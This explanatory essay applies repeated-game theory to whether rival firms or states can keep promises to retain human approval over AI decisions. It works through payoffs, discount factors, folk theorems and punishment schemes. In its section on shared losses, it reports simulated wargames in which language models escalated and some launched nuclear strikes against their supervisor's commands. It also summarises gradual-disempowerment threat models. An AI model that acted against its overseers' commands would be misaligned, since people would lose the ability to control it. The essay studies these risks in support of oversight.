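# When can rival firms or states sustain an agreement to keep humans in AI decisions? A repeated-game analysis

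## What would the parties promise, and why would one of them break the promise?

An oversight commitment is a promise between rival firms or states that each will keep humans in a named class of decisions that AI could otherwise make. A party breaches the commitment when it lets AI make decisions reserved for people. No court can force a great power to keep such a promise, so the promise has to rest on each party's own interest in keeping it. The theory of repeated games, which covers players who face the same choice again and again, gives conditions under which self-interest is enough. Few formal models treat human oversight directly. Most of the relevant ones describe a related problem, such as a race to build more powerful AI, and their results apply to oversight only by analogy.

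### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop when a decision takes effect only after a person approves it. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Humans are out of the loop when nobody can approve or halt the individual decision.

US weapons policy makes roughly the same distinctions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises a Defense Department directive under which a missile that steers itself to a target still counts as "human in the loop" if an operator picked the target. A weapon that picks its own targets while operators can halt it is "on the loop". One that needs no further intervention after activation is "out of the loop".

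Others use "human in the loop" more loosely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply it to anyone who gives feedback, validates output, makes decisions or labels data. By that definition, a company could claim a human in the loop because its staff label training examples. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists another arrangement, the human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance but does not approve individual decisions.

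Official wording can leave the same gap. The US directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A second paper from the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that this does not require a human in the loop, because a commander can assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. Two states could agree to the same wording and build quite different weapons. A commitment therefore has to specify the arrangement, though even the strictest definition allows for a reviewer who approves everything.

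The parties also have to agree on which decisions the promise covers. One candidate is the use of military force, from a single drone strike up to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, which *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) discusses. According to the US Treasury Secretary, American and Chinese leaders reached an understanding on military decisions in November 2026. Another candidate is firms' commercial decisions. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy regulator, names credit approvals and recruitment among the decisions that automated systems already shape. The third candidate is AI research inside laboratories: which experiments to run, which changes go into the next model, and how much access an AI agent gets to the laboratory's own computers.

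Nobody proposes to keep people in every decision. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) compared US policy on weapons and driverless cars. Defence policy required human judgment, while federal transport guidance no longer assumed a human driver, because removing the driver was the expected benefit.

### What a party gains by removing people

The most obvious gain from breaking the promise is speed. AI agents produce plans and intermediate steps faster than their users can meaningfully review them, as Mitchell and colleagues describe, so a rule that a person must approve each step limits the whole process to the speed of human review. In war, a weapon that must wait for approval may never fire if an enemy has cut communications. The Congressional Research Service notes that autonomous weapons could still operate in those conditions.

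Cost is another reason to break the promise. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which the cost of automating a task falls steeply as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result stays high because human time and experience are limited. In the model, this gap widens until it is privately rational for firms to deploy systems that nobody has checked. If the model is right, the saving from dropping human approval rises as AI improves, and so does the temptation to breach.

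Many recent studies have tested whether human review also makes decisions worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two, by 0.35 standard deviations. The same team's 2024 analysis, mostly of older systems, had found the same pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) highlights the split in those earlier results that matters for delegation. The combination did better than the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations where the person was stronger, and worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was stronger.

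The 0.35 only approximates the loss from adding a person to an AI. In some of those comparisons the person was the better performer, and choosing the higher of two measured scores slightly overstates the better performer's ability, since part of any lead is luck. Results also differed enormously between experiments. Still, the direction of the effect is hard to dismiss, and single experiments show how it comes about. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were deceptive, with advice from a model that was right 90% of the time. They were right only 76% of the time because they overruled good advice.

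People also make the opposite mistake of following the AI when they should overrule it. The EDPS cites a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

A better-designed process can shrink the loss. In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians and an AI first made independent diagnoses, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. The clinicians were 85% accurate when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% accurate when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% when they used ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not statistically significantly different from the two joint workflows. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI divided the work. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) emphasises what the people learn.

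However, Mitchell and colleagues review evidence that continued use of AI wears down the vigilance and expertise a reviewer needs, so the person who approves decisions this year may be a worse judge of them in three years.

So a party that breaks the promise may decide faster and more cheaply, and it may also decide better on tasks where the AI is already stronger. That makes the promise harder to keep than one that forbids something plainly bad. But the experiments mostly concern tasks with a measurable right answer, and average scores are poor evidence about rare, very large errors. The risk of such errors is much of the reason for wanting a person in a military decision.

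### What everyone loses when all of them do it

Some of the danger from automated decisions affects everybody. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that the speed, autonomy and unpredictability of military AI open new paths to escalation. It cites a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national decision-makers in a simulated world. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most took violent or nuclear action in rare cases. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes in violation of their supervisor's commands. These were role-playing exercises with models that are now old, so they don't estimate how often a deployed system would do the same. But they show how a crisis could escalate out of control when both sides delegate, because each system reacts to the other before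 a person has reviewed what either one did.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower loss that could happen without an accident or a hostile AI. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today for two reasons. People steer these systems openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also cannot run without human work and thought, which gives people leverage even when they don't consciously use it. For example, a government funded by its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them productive and reasonably content, and soldiers can refuse an order.

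Once AI supplies the labour, the revenue and the security forces, people lose the leverage they had from providing them, and their open forms of influence weaken too. The nearest precedent in the paper is the rentier state, which depends less on its citizens because it lives on revenue from a source such as oil. Competition drives the change even if nobody wants it, because companies that keep strict human oversight lose ground to those that cede control to AI, and states that rely on people for defence or administration lose ground to those that do not.

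Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters and legislators may fail to stop this because losses of human influence reinforce one another. Firms that grow rich on AI labour can spend the money on shaping law and public opinion, and a state that supports citizens out of AI profits gains power over them. Their claim about competitive pressure fits the evidence on speed, cost and accuracy fairly well. Their claim that the loss would become permanent is much less secure, because it rests on incentives and historical parallels, and nobody has measured how quickly people lose formal power after losing economic leverage.

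### The choice in a single round

Game theorists model this conflict as a stage game, a single round that the parties play repeatedly. Two parties, A and B, each choose to comply or breach without knowing the other's choice. Four payoffs describe what a round is worth to a party, in whatever units it cares about. A party gets T if it alone breaches, C if both comply, P if both breach and S if it alone complies. The running example uses T = 5, C = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

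| | B complies | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaches** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 5 by breaching. If B breaches, A gets 0 by complying and 1 by breaching. A therefore does better by breaching, whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both breach and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both complied.

This is the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual breach is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither party can gain by changing its own choice alone. The numbers are invented, but for a single round only their order matters (T > C > P > S). The loss from a breach falls on the other party. When A switches from complying to breaching, A gains 1 or 2 while B loses 3 or 4.

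Other work describes the same incentives in related cases. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of written dilemmas for testing AI models, includes one in which two dominant AI companies must each decide whether to support full automation of their clients' staff or insist on keeping humans in the loop. Both do well if both show restraint, but a company does best by automating alone and worst by holding back alone. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate more jobs than is good for them collectively, leaving both owners and workers worse off. It is about employment, so it bears on oversight only by analogy. The automation tax it proposes would also need an outside enforcer, which rival states lack.

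### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

The analysis so far depends on T being larger than C, which it may not be. Suppose removing people also creates a 15% chance of an accident that causes a loss of 20, which adds an expected loss of 3 that the table left out. The effect of this loss on the agreement depends on who bears it.

| Who bears the extra loss of 3 | T | C | P | S | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
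| Nobody (running example) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Only a party that breaches | 2 | 3 | −2 | 0 | Complying is always better |
| Both parties, once either breaches | 2 | 3 | −2 | −3 | Assurance game |

If the danger falls on the party that removes its people, that party has reason enough to keep them. A bank whose unsupervised lending model ruins only the bank needs no treaty with other banks. (A smaller private loss, between 1 and 2, gives an awkward middle case in which each party wants to breach only if the other does not.)

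The last row assumes that one breach creates the whole danger and a second adds nothing. Each party then prefers to do whatever the other does. If the other breaches, the danger has arrived anyway, and complying only adds a competitive loss. Game theorists call this an assurance game or trust dilemma. It has two equilibria, one in which both parties comply and one in which both breach. Neither party gains by breaching if the other complies, so the obstacle is each party's doubt that the other will comply. With the numbers in the table, A expects to do better by complying if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to comply. If the shared loss is 10 instead of 3, about 11% is enough.

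In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma of this sort because it endangers the states that take part. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues reach a more mixed conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), using a model in which two states each choose to race, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause without any enforcement. If they fear it somewhat less, they can face a trust dilemma. If they fear it less than a rival's victory, both race, and this is most likely when they are evenly matched. In another case, which a symmetric table cannot show, the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

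Both works are about halting the development of superintelligence, so they apply to human approval of decisions only by analogy. The analogy is closest for AI research inside laboratories, where the feared accident is much the same. It is weakest for ordinary commercial decisions, where the firm keeps the savings but the whole society shares the loss of human influence, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Military decisions fall somewhere in between.

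Government statements do not settle which game applies. According to the Congressional Research Service, US defence officials have stated that the United States may be compelled to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do. That implies P is greater than S, which is true in both games. The statement leaves open whether the United States would want such weapons if its competitors held back.

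The table can also be wrong about C and P, because a party's leaders may not count the public's loss of influence as a loss. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI administrators, if successfully controlled, would not build independent power bases or defy orders out of conviction, which makes them attractive to a government that prizes control. Such a government might prefer that everyone breach, and it would then have no reason to make the promise.

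### Playing more than once

Where the prisoner's dilemma describes the situation, repetition can give each party a reason to keep the promise. If A and B will face each other again next month, A still gains an extra 2 by breaching today, but B can respond by breaching too. A then gets 1 per round instead of 3 for as long as B keeps breaching. A therefore has to weigh a single gain of 2 against losing 2 in each of those later rounds.

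How much those later losses matter to a party depends on its discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 for the weight it gives to the next round relative to this one. A loss of 2 in the next round counts as 1.8 today if δ is 0.9, but only 0.4 if δ is 0.2. A government facing an election it expects to lose, or a firm convinced the race will end within a year, behaves like a party with a low δ.

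B can only respond to what it finds out, so the threat also requires each party to have some way of monitoring what the other has done. Human approval is hard to monitor because an observer may see that a drone fired, or that a bank refused a loan, without knowing whether a person approved it. If A can breach unseen for ten rounds while B keeps complying, A collects 5 in each round. The punishment also starts ten rounds later, so A gives it much less weight when deciding whether to breach.

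## How patient must the parties be if every breach is seen at once?

Suppose each party learns of any breach before the next round starts, which game theorists call perfect monitoring. This assumption is unrealistic for most AI decisions, but it gives the lowest level of patience that could sustain an agreement.

### The threat of permanent breach

Let A and B both follow the harshest trigger strategy: comply until someone breaches, then breach in every later round. If A keeps complying, it gets C now, C in the next round, and so on. The next round counts δ times as much as this one and the round after that δ², so the whole stream is worth

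C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ)

If A breaches instead, it gets T once. B then breaches forever, and A does best to do the same, because P is more than S. Breaching is therefore worth

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

A keeps the promise if complying is worth at least as much:

C/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives

C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP

and collecting the terms in δ gives

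δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − P)

In the running example this threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A party with a δ of 0.9 gets 30 from complying and 14 from breaching, so it complies. With a δ of 0.2 it gets 3.75 from complying and 5.25 from breaching, so it breaches. Waiting for a better moment to breach doesn't help, because A faces the same comparison in every round.

The threat also has to be believable. Once both parties have started to breach forever, neither can gain by complying alone, so neither has a reason to abandon the punishment by itself. They might both like to forgive and start again, a difficulty discussed in the next section. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if neither party can gain by deviating alone after any possible history, including histories that should never occur.

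Below 0.5 no other threat within this game would keep both parties complying, because permanent breach is already the worst that A and B can do to each other. The threshold does move with the payoffs, though:

| | T | C | P | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Breaching alone pays more | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Mutual compliance is worth more | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
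| Mutual breach is less bad | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |

A government that expects to live comfortably in a world of automated decisions is therefore harder to hold to the promise, even if it would prefer that everyone comply. The formula does not include S, which is a weakness.

### The folk theorem

The trigger result is one case of the folk theorem, which game theorists knew and used before anyone published it. Stating the theorem exactly requires two definitions.

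A pair of payoffs is feasible if the parties can reach it as an average over the outcomes in the table. For example, they could use a public lottery to choose which outcome to play each round. In the running example, the feasible pairs fill a four-sided figure with corners at (3, 3), (0, 5), (5, 0) and (1, 1).

A party's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. A can get 5 if B complies, but if B breaches, the best A can do is breach too and get 1. A's minmax payoff is therefore 1, the same as P.

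Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) state the classical version in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. For any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its minmax payoff, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium in which each player gets exactly its specified payoff on average, provided the players discount the future little enough.

Patient parties can sustain many agreements besides full compliance. Suppose a lottery decides each round, with equal chances, whether both parties comply or only A does. A then averages 1.5 and B averages 4. Both averages are above 1, so patient parties can sustain even this lopsided deal, in which one state keeps humans in all its decisions and the other does so half the time. But the deal requires more patience than full compliance does. A is most tempted to breach in a round when both should comply,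 and if the punishment is permanent breach, A complies in that round only if δ is at least 0.8.

A Nash equilibrium may rest on threats that nobody would carry out, because threats that work are never tested. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, showed that patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening to play a Nash equilibrium of the single round forever after a breach. This threat can sustain any payoffs that all the players prefer to those of that equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that, although Friedman was explicitly concerned only with Nash equilibria of the repeated game, his strategies are also subgame-perfect. The threat is credible because the punishment is itself an equilibrium.

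In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual breach is both the single-round equilibrium and the minmax outcome, so Friedman's result covers every payoff pair in the folk theorem. The two results differ when parties can hurt each other more than by breaching. If A could also cut off B's supply of chips, though this would also hurt A, B's minmax payoff would fall below 1, but A might not want to carry out the threat.

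Fudenberg and Maskin proved that with two players the folk theorem still holds for subgame-perfect equilibrium. After a breach, each player holds the other to its minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the agreement. If either departs from the punishment, the count starts again. Both players accept the punishment because departing from it would delay their return to the agreement.

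With three or more players, this can fail. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which three players always receive identical payoffs, 1 each if all three make the same choice and 0 otherwise. Two of them can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4, however patient the players are. Because payoffs are identical, the punishers suffer as much as the culprit and can't be rewarded afterwards without rewarding the culprit too.

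Their theorem for three or more players therefore adds a condition called full dimensionality, which requires the set of feasible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. One player's payoff can then vary independently of the others', which makes it possible to give the punishers a small reward after they punish. Rival states and firms probably meet this condition, since their gains and losses do not move together exactly. Friedman's simpler threat of a return to mutual breach does not require it.

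### What goes into the discount factor

Impatience is only one part of δ. The other parts are the chance that the relationship continues and the length of a round.

A party that discounts the future at 5% a year values a payoff next year at 1/1.05, or about 0.95, of the same payoff today. If it also sees a 10% chance each year that the relationship will end for reasons unrelated to any breach, its δ for a one-year round is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86.

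That is well above 0.5. With the other payoffs unchanged, this party would prefer to breach only if T exceeded 15, five times the value of mutual compliance. Alternatively, the yearly chance of the relationship ending would have to rise to about 48%. In this example, expecting the relationship to end soon weakens the agreement much more than ordinary impatience does.

The length of a round is the time a party can enjoy its breach before the others respond. Even if B sees the breach at once, it may need months or years to build and deploy autonomous systems of its own. The same party, with the same 5% and 10%, has a very different δ depending on that delay:

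| Time before the other party can respond | δ |
|---|---|
| One month | 0.99 |
| One year | 0.86 |
| Four years | 0.54 |
| Five years | 0.46 |

With the running payoffs, the promise holds if B can respond within about four and a half years. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the same condition for states in continuous time. The yearly discount rate times the delay must not exceed the natural logarithm of (T − P)/(T − C), which is 0.69 here. In Fearon's model, the delay also includes the time to discover a breach, which matters once parties can hide their use of AI.

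All of this assumes that nobody knows when the last round will come. If A and B know that the tenth round is the last, there is no later round in which to punish a breach, so both breach. Both can foresee this, so the threat of a breach in the tenth round cannot deter one in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed end, the only equilibrium is for both to breach in every round.

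However, Fudenberg and Maskin prove that a small doubt about the other player can undo this result. If each party thinks there is a small chance that the other is committed to the trigger strategy regardless of its interests, a long enough game has an equilibrium in which both comply until near the end. Fearon also attaches little importance to the last-round problem, because it need not arise if the parties do not share knowledge of the exact end date.

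### What shortens the horizon

Fearon thinks government leaders' personal impatience probably explains little. Elections, unstable governments, domestic pressure to renege and changes in what the agreement is worth are more likely to vary from case to case.

The effect of an election depends on whether the government cares about what happens after it leaves office. If a government has a 50% chance of losing office within a year and cares only about what happens while it governs, its δ for a one-year round is 0.95 × 0.50, or 0.48, and it breaches. If it also cares about the country after it leaves, the agreement ends for it only if a successor scraps it. If a successor would do so with a one-in-five chance, the yearly risk of an ending is 10%, and δ is 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.86. An oversight commitment that the opposition also supports is therefore much safer than one that only the current leader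 supports.

Rival states can have long time horizons despite deep hostility. Fearon argues that for most of the Cold War, neither American nor Soviet leaders worried much that the other side was too impatient or politically unstable to keep an agreement, and both expected to go on dealing with each other.

Firms are probably less patient, especially small ones that depend on new money. Suppose investors in an AI company require a return of 25% a year, and its managers see a 30% yearly chance that it will run out of cash or be bought by a larger company. Its δ for a one-year round is 0.80 × 0.70, or 0.56, which leaves little margin above 0.5. These figures are invented but plausible for a start-up. If rivals could respond within three months, the company's δ would be about 0.87. Funding pressure can also raise T, because a company about to raise money gains extra from a saving or a product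 launch that it can show to investors now.

If the present owners expect to sell the company to a buyer who would drop the promise anyway, they may ignore everything that happens after the sale. But a buyer who knows that rivals will retaliate against a breach should pay less for the company, so the owners bear some of the cost of the breach. This happens only if the buyer can find out about the breach before the sale.

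### Possible is not the same as likely

The main objection to the folk theorem is that it shows what patient parties could do without predicting what they will do. If A expects B to breach in every round, A should breach in every round too, and mutual breach remains an equilibrium however high δ is. So a δ of 0.86 is compatible with a stable agreement, with no agreement, and with many lopsided arrangements in between. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja et al., 2026) similarly finds that game theory gives limited guidance on AI agents that negotiate contracts, because games like the ones it studies also have equilibria in which no exchange takes place.

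One reply is to ask which equilibrium is safer for a party that is unsure what the other will do. The trigger calculation assumed that B would start by complying. If B breaches from the start, A gets S in the first round and is worse off than if it had breached too. Spagnolo and Blonski (2001) showed that this risk makes cooperation implausible in many repeated prisoner's dilemmas where it is an equilibrium.

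Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, set out axioms that a rule for choosing between equilibria should satisfy, and derived a threshold strictly above the usual one:

δ ≥ (T − S − C + P)/(T − S)

In the running example, this threshold is (5 − 0 − 3 + 1)/5, or 0.6. A later section describes laboratory tests that support it as a predictor of behaviour.

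There is a more intuitive way to reach the same number. Suppose A thinks it equally likely that B will follow the trigger strategy or breach from the start. If A follows the trigger strategy, it expects the average of C/(1 − δ) and S + δP/(1 − δ). If A breaches from the start, it expects the average of T + δP/(1 − δ) and P/(1 − δ). Setting the first average at least equal to the second and multiplying through by 2(1 − δ) leaves

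C − P ≥ (1 − δ)(T − S)

which rearranges to the stricter threshold. A strategy that does better under this even-odds belief is said to be risk-dominant.

Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, generalises the calculation to any belief. If p is the probability A puts on B following the trigger strategy, the lowest δ in the running example is (1 + p)/(1 + 3p):

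| A's belief that B will follow the trigger strategy | Lowest δ at which A does so too |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.85 |

The party with a δ of 0.86 should try complying even if it thinks there is only about a 9% chance that B will comply. The start-up with a δ of 0.56 needs to be about 65% sure that its rival will comply. Andres argues that talking beforehand lowers the threshold by making each player more confident, though not certain, that the other will cooperate. Andres uses 90% as a typical level of confidence after communication. So even an unenforceable declaration could help a little if the other side believes it.

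Unlike the ordinary threshold, the stricter one depends on S, the payoff from complying alone. If A's S falls from 0 to −5, the stricter threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.8, while the ordinary one stays at 0.5. This matters most for military decisions. A bank that keeps human loan officers while its rival automates loses some business, but an army that waits for human approval while its enemy does not could lose a battle. Anything that protects a party that complies alone, such as good defences against autonomous weapons, makes it safer to try the agreement.

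The 0.6 figure relies on the even-odds belief, a convention for a player with no information, and nobody has shown that this belief describes what Washington thinks of Beijing. The intuitive derivation also allows B only two strategies. But the same figure can be derived in other ways. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, shows that when the stricter threshold is met, there is an equilibrium that survives imperfect monitoring and small changes in the players' payoffs. In it, players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection and otherwise randomise.

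Risk-dominance also matters because of how players learn. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that players who learn independently, with some random error, end up in the risk-dominant equilibrium even when everyone would do better in another. By analogy, firms that only watch one another and adjust their use of AI could drift into mutual breach even if each is patient enough to sustain an agreement.

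### Patient parties bargain harder

A and B also have to agree on terms. Each will want to reserve for humans the decisions where its rival's AI is strongest, and to exempt those where its own AI is strongest. Fearon argues that patience can make these terms harder to settle, even though it makes an agreement easier to enforce. Fearon's model is about international agreements in general, such as those on arms and trade, so it applies to oversight by analogy.

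In the model, two states first dispute which of two deals to adopt. Each prefers either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better, and each holds out in the hope that the other will give way. Both lose from non-cooperation until one concedes. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each enforces the deal by threatening to breach it permanently if the other ever breaches it.

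A patient state has more reason to hold out for a better deal, because the deal will benefit it for many years and it loses little by waiting. Fearon gives an example in which the preferred deal is worth 20% more than the other and both states discount by 10% a year. In the equilibrium with the longest delays, they settle within a year about 63% of the time, and the average wait is one year. The average wait in the model is inversely proportional to the discount rate, so it would be two years at 5% and ten years at 1%. Even two years might be too long if both states expected AI to transform their economies in that time.

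The result depends on only two deals being possible. If states can offer any compromise and know each other's interests, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement however patient the states are. If states have private information, predictions vary by model, and some models again predict longer delays because a state holds out to prove it can do without a deal.

The early Cold War fits Fearon's account fairly well. In 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up that bargaining power for little in return. Dulles was prepared to bear the cost of the arms race because he thought the Soviets would probably have to give way first. Poor monitoring was also an obstacle, but Fearon doubts that it was the main one, since the American side often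 preferred to wait for better terms. A state that believes it leads in AI might reason the same way about a limit on automated decisions.

Fearon argues that states will not bargain seriously over an agreement they expect to be unable to enforce. They may discuss monitoring, sign something vague for political reasons, or not negotiate at all. The treaties that states did negotiate in earnest are therefore mostly those that looked enforceable from the start, so good compliance with them is little evidence that states would comply with treaties that are harder to enforce.

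Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, found that when players bargain repeatedly over a resource and their strength changes over time, a higher chance of further rounds can make the outcome worse for them as a group. A party that expects to grow weaker has reason to fear that its rival will later use its strength to demand more, and this fear matters more when further rounds are more likely.

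Parties can speed up the bargaining by committing for a shorter period. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) examined a random sample of international agreements and found that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with one or with a short expected life. Some of the difference may arise because states put end dates on agreements that were easier to reach anyway. An end date also brings back the last-round problem, since a party that is sure the commitment will lapse in five years has little to lose by breaching in the fifth. Negotiating the renewal well before expiry would reduce that danger, as long as each party still believed it would lose the renewal if it breached.

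## What punishment would deter a breach, and would anyone carry it out?

The 0.5 threshold depends on B's threat to remove its own people from the same class of decisions permanently if A breaches. An impatient party might breach anyway, so deterring it would take a larger punishment. But a punishment deters only if the injured party would impose it, and B would also lose by removing its people.

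### How large the punishment must be

Suppose a breach costs A an extra x in every later round, for example in lost trade, on top of the return to mutual breach. A then gets P − x in those rounds instead of P, and it keeps the promise if

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − P + x)

| Extra penalty per round (x) | A's payoff in each later round | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −3 | 0.25 |
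| 6 | −5 | 0.20 |

Deterrence depends on the penalty A expects. If A thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that B will impose the penalty of 4, the threat deters A no more than a certain penalty of 1 would.

Shrinking the gain from a breach also helps. Cutting T from 5 to 4 reduces the lowest δ to 0.33, the same effect as an extra penalty of 2 in every later round. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements to limit an AI race by how much the first state to defect would increase its chance of winning. The same test could help the parties choose between versions of an oversight commitment.

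Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, worked out how harsh a credible threat can be. Each player has a worst equilibrium, which is the continuation of the game that gives it the lowest payoff while leaving no player a reason to deviate. Threatening each offender with its own worst equilibrium sustains any cooperation that a milder credible threat could, because a harsher punishment never makes a breach more attractive. *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005) makes the same point about cartels, that the severity of the punishments members can credibly threaten limits how far they can collude.

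Abreu's result means the parties can punish a small breach as harshly as a large one, and if the offender resists its punishment, they start it again from the beginning. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) instead draws on the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom and adds a penalty to the prisoner's dilemma that grows with each violation. Abreu's harsh threats do no harm as long as nobody has to carry them out. But when monitoring is unreliable, innocent parties will sometimes suffer the punishment, so the case for starting with a small penalty is stronger.

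A harsh punishment can also be short. Suppose each party can impose a sanction that lowers the other's payoff by 4 and its own by 1. A's minmax payoff, the lowest that B can hold it to, then falls from 1 to −3. B would not impose the sanction if the game had only one round, so it needs an incentive from later rounds. *Repeated Games* (Manea, 2016) describes a "stick and carrot" scheme from Abreu's work that provides this incentive. It works like Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player punishment but needs only one punishment round, which the parties repeat if either fails to carry out its part.

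Here, both would breach and sanction each other in the bad round, for a payoff of −4 each. A gains 2 by breaching but loses 7 in the next round, so a δ of 2/7, or about 0.29, is enough to deter a breach. During the bad round, A could gain 1 by not sanctioning, but it would lose 7 a round later.

### The temptation to forgive

The stick and permanent mutual breach both hurt the punisher as well as the party that breached. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that players who can talk to each other would carry out such punishments. Suppose two parties, A and B, each have a δ of 0.86. After A breaches, permanent mutual breach is worth 7.1 to each of them, and a return to cooperation is worth 21.4. A will propose that they overlook the breach, and B gains 14.3 by agreeing. If A foresees this, it expects 23.4 from breaching and 21.4 from complying, so it breaches.

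This problem is especially serious for human oversight because the punishment recreates the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. Suppose that in any round with a breach, accidents reduce each party's expected payoff by 1. T is then 4 and P is 0, and the lowest δ at which the punishment deters a breach falls from 0.50 to 0.25. But B now gives up 3 per round to punish A, instead of 2. Making mutual breach more dangerous therefore strengthens the deterrent if A expects B to carry out the punishment, but makes that threat less credible. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies a related test to a pause in AI development, where the threat to restart is credible only if restarting is worth the added risk.

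B could punish for a limited time. With a δ of 0.86 and one-year rounds, two years of mutual breach would be enough to deter A. The start-up from the previous section, with a δ of 0.56, would need three. Limiting the punishment reduces the damage, although both parties would still gain by resuming cooperation at once. It also works only if B can return to human review afterwards. An organisation that has dismissed its reviewers, or let their skills decay, may be unable to do so after two years of automation.

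Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is better for both players than another. An equilibrium that punishes a breach with permanent mutual breach fails this test, since both parties prefer the cooperation they started with.

Not all economists accept the test. Farrell and Maskin point out that no threat would work if past behaviour never affected later choices, so the dispute is about how far the past can constrain players who would now prefer to ignore it. They describe an alternative by de Marzo in which any player can insist on the original agreement at any time, which makes cooperation much easier to sustain. A state could imitate this by writing automatic sanctions into law, so that forgiving a breach would require a new vote. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* calls a satisfactory treatment of renegotiation a longstanding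 challenge.

### Making the offender comply alone

B has no temptation to forgive A if B profits from the punishment. Suppose that after A's breach, A must keep humans in its decisions for one round while B removes humans from its own. A gets 0 in that round and B gets 5. Then both comply again. If A refuses to comply alone, it must still do so for one round before B resumes complying.

The table compares this with other responses to a single breach, at δ = 0.86. A gets 21.4 if it never breaches, so any response that leaves it with less deters a breach. B's totals begin in the round after the breach.

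| Response to A's breach | A's total from breaching | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| B forgives A | 23.4 | 21.4 |
| Both breach forever | 11.1 | 7.1 |
| A complies alone for one round | 20.8 | 23.4 |
| Both comply, and B imposes one round of sanctions that cost A 4 and B 1 | 20.0 | 20.4 |
| Both comply, and A pays B 3 | 20.8 | 24.4 |

Of the punishments, only A's round of complying alone and the payment leave B better off than forgiveness does. The sanction leaves B worse off, so B might waive it, but the loss is only 1.

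A accepts its round of complying alone because this restores cooperation. Accepting is worth 18.4 to A, while refusing for a round and then accepting is worth 16.8. One such round deters a breach if δ is at least 0.67, and two rounds deter it if δ is at least 0.58. If a fair coin flip after each round determines whether the punishment ends, the threshold falls to 0.50, the same as for permanent mutual breach.

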